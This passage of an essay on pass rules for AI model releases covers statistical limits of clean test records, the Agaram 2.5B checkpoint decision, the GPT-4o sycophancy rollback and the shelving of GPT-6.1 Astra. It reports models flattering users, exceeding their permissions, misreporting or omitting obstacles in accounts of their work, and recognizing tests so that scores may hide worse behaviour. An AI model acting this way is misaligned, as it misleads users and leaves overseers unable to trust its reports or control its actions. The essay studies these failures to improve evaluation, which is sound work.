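These limits assume that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit after 300 clean trials rises from 1% to 1.25%.

Selection makes a clean record even less informative. A candidate that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all 100 prompts in a test. If 20 such candidates fail independently, an average of about seven will have clean records, and there is a 99.99% chance that at least one will. A team that picks a candidate for its clean record would then release a model that is no safer than the other 19. If the candidates all fail on the same few prompts, they will tend to have clean records together or not at all, but those records still won't identify a safer candidate. The team needs new prompts to measure the chosen candidate's failure rate.

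Requiring zero failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, fails a 300-prompt test about a quarter of the time. If the team instead used 473 prompts and allowed one failure, the same model would pass 92% of the time, and the test would still rule out a rate of 1%. The team has to include the allowance in the rule from the start, because excusing a failure afterwards raises the limit.

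No practical test of ordinary prompts can rule out failures that matter at the scale of the largest assistants. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A serious failure that reached one in a million would affect 500 people every week, and ruling out that rate would take about 3 million clean trials. Developers therefore write prompts meant to provoke the failure. The failure rate on those prompts will not match the rate in everyday use, but it can show whether B is more easily provoked than A. Developers also have to monitor the model after release and be ready to withdraw it.

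### The Agaram 2.5B release

In October 2026, a small team released a Tamil and English assistant. Their report, *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026), details the rules they set themselves and where they broke them. An earlier version had run as a public preview for four days. About two thirds of its replies in the first two days were failures, many of them incoherent or off topic. The team then trained a new version from the same base model and had to decide which checkpoint, if any, should replace the preview model.

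They used all three kinds of pass rule. They set the development requirements before the pilot runs, and the requirements for 100 sealed prompts before any model had answered those prompts. The finalist was the checkpoint from step 700 of a 1,029-step run.

| Requirement | Result at step 700 |
|---|---|
| Development translation score within 1.0 of the preview model's, in both directions | Met |
| No failures on questions about the model's identity or on crisis messages | Failed one identity item |
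| Tool-use score no lower than the preview model's | Met |
| Net preference of at least +10 over the preview model on sealed prompts, with the 95% interval above zero | Met: +30 (14.5 to 45.0) |
| The same preference over an earlier training run | Not met: +3 (−12.5 to 18.5) |

No checkpoint met the development rule. Those from step 700 onward each failed only one item, in which they accepted a user's false claim that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, the name of a Google model. Kumaresan and colleagues waived that item and chose the earliest checkpoint within 2 points of the best remaining score on development conversations.

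The waiver did little to favor a lucky checkpoint, since all the later ones failed the same item. But it let the researchers release a model with a known fault, which they disclosed. The "no failures" requirement was also weaker than it sounds, because it covered only 15 identity items and 10 crisis messages, and the researchers had written some of the training data in response to failures on them. Even if the crisis messages had been a fresh random sample, ten successes would leave a failure rate of up to 26% possible.

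The 2-point band was narrow for a noisy measure. A score near 46% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 5 points, and the model that judged the replies was not very consistent. In an earlier comparison, it had rated 57 of the preview model's 100 replies usable, then 46, 49 and 52 when it judged the same replies three more times. Still, taking the earliest checkpoint in the band gave the team a fixed rule for settling near ties.

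Kumaresan and colleagues froze the step 700 checkpoint before it answered any sealed prompt. A language model, Kimi K3, then compared the checkpoint's replies with each opponent's, judging every pair in both orders. The lead over the preview model is nearly four standard errors, so correcting for two comparisons would hardly weaken the evidence for it. The lead over the earlier run could easily be chance, so the checkpoint did not meet the joint rule.

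The rule was hard to pass with only 100 prompts instead of the planned 200. The measured preference had to be at least about +15 for the interval to be entirely above zero, so the written minimum of +10 had no effect. A model with a true net preference of +10 over an opponent would have met the requirement only about a quarter of the time, compared with about 44% of the time with 200 prompts.

The comparisons with the two opponents also measure different things. People had used the preview model, so beating it is good evidence that the update helped. The earlier run was never a realistic candidate for release, because it scored 47.6 on English-to-Tamil translation, compared with 54.3 for the preview model and 56.9 for step 700. A more suitable rule would have required the new model to beat the preview model and to be not much worse in conversation than the earlier run. But with 10 points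 as the margin for "not much worse", the new model would have failed that rule too, because the interval reaches −12.5.

Releasing step 700 was defensible, given its clear lead over the preview model and its better translation. But the team made that judgment after seeing the results, and its written rule did not support the release. Kumaresan and colleagues disclose the decision as one of five departures from their plans, so readers can discount the results as they see fit. The other four are the waiver, the smaller number of sealed prompts, a choice among pilot runs that had no written rule, and a further round of training after an earlier test had failed. The rules did prevent some releases earlier in the project. The team did not release four checkpoints from a repair round, which all missed the requirement for tool use, or the earlier run, which failed on translation.

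No person rated the sealed replies, so the release had no human comparison to check the judge's verdict against. A strong preference also did not mean more correct answers. On a separate set of 50 everyday prompts, the judge rated 25 of the new model's replies usable, compared with 24 of the preview model's. Most of the unusable replies were factually wrong. For example, the new model answered "knife" when asked for the two-bladed tool used to cut paper.

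### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had far more evidence when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, but it still released a model that flattered people, reinforced their anger and doubts, and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard tests looked good before launch, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

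A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test measured the same kind of ratings, along with preferences and usage. If people tend to reward agreement, training makes the model more agreeable, and it then scores higher on the test for that reason, even with new users and narrow confidence intervals.

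The expert testers' view was more independent but vague. None had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Holding back a release over every such doubt would block many good updates. A better rule might be to delay a release when several testers share a doubt, until someone has written a test for it. A test aimed at the change in tone might have exposed the flattery, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

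OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time. Its blocking safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and it used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.

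Monitoring limited the damage. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the old version on Monday, and the rollback took about a day.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that seemed better at its main job. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its permissions and the other whether it reported its actions properly. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI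 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

This looks like a joint rule in which greater ability could not offset a decline in safety. The two faults also make each other worse, since a model that exceeds its permissions does more harm if it hides having done so. Such harm can occur inside the company too, and OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

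Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) described the decision as a delay, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

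That fault resembles one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The decline may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have judged it acceptable because the model stayed within its permissions. Without knowing the margin and the number of attempts, an outsider can't tell whether the model met the same bar or a lower one. The system card also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes tests. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores may therefore hide worse behavior in ordinary use, and comparing new scores with old ones wouldn't detect that.

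Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. Publishing the pass rule before testing would let regulators and outside testers see when a company had changed its standard between models, though it would not settle who should decide.
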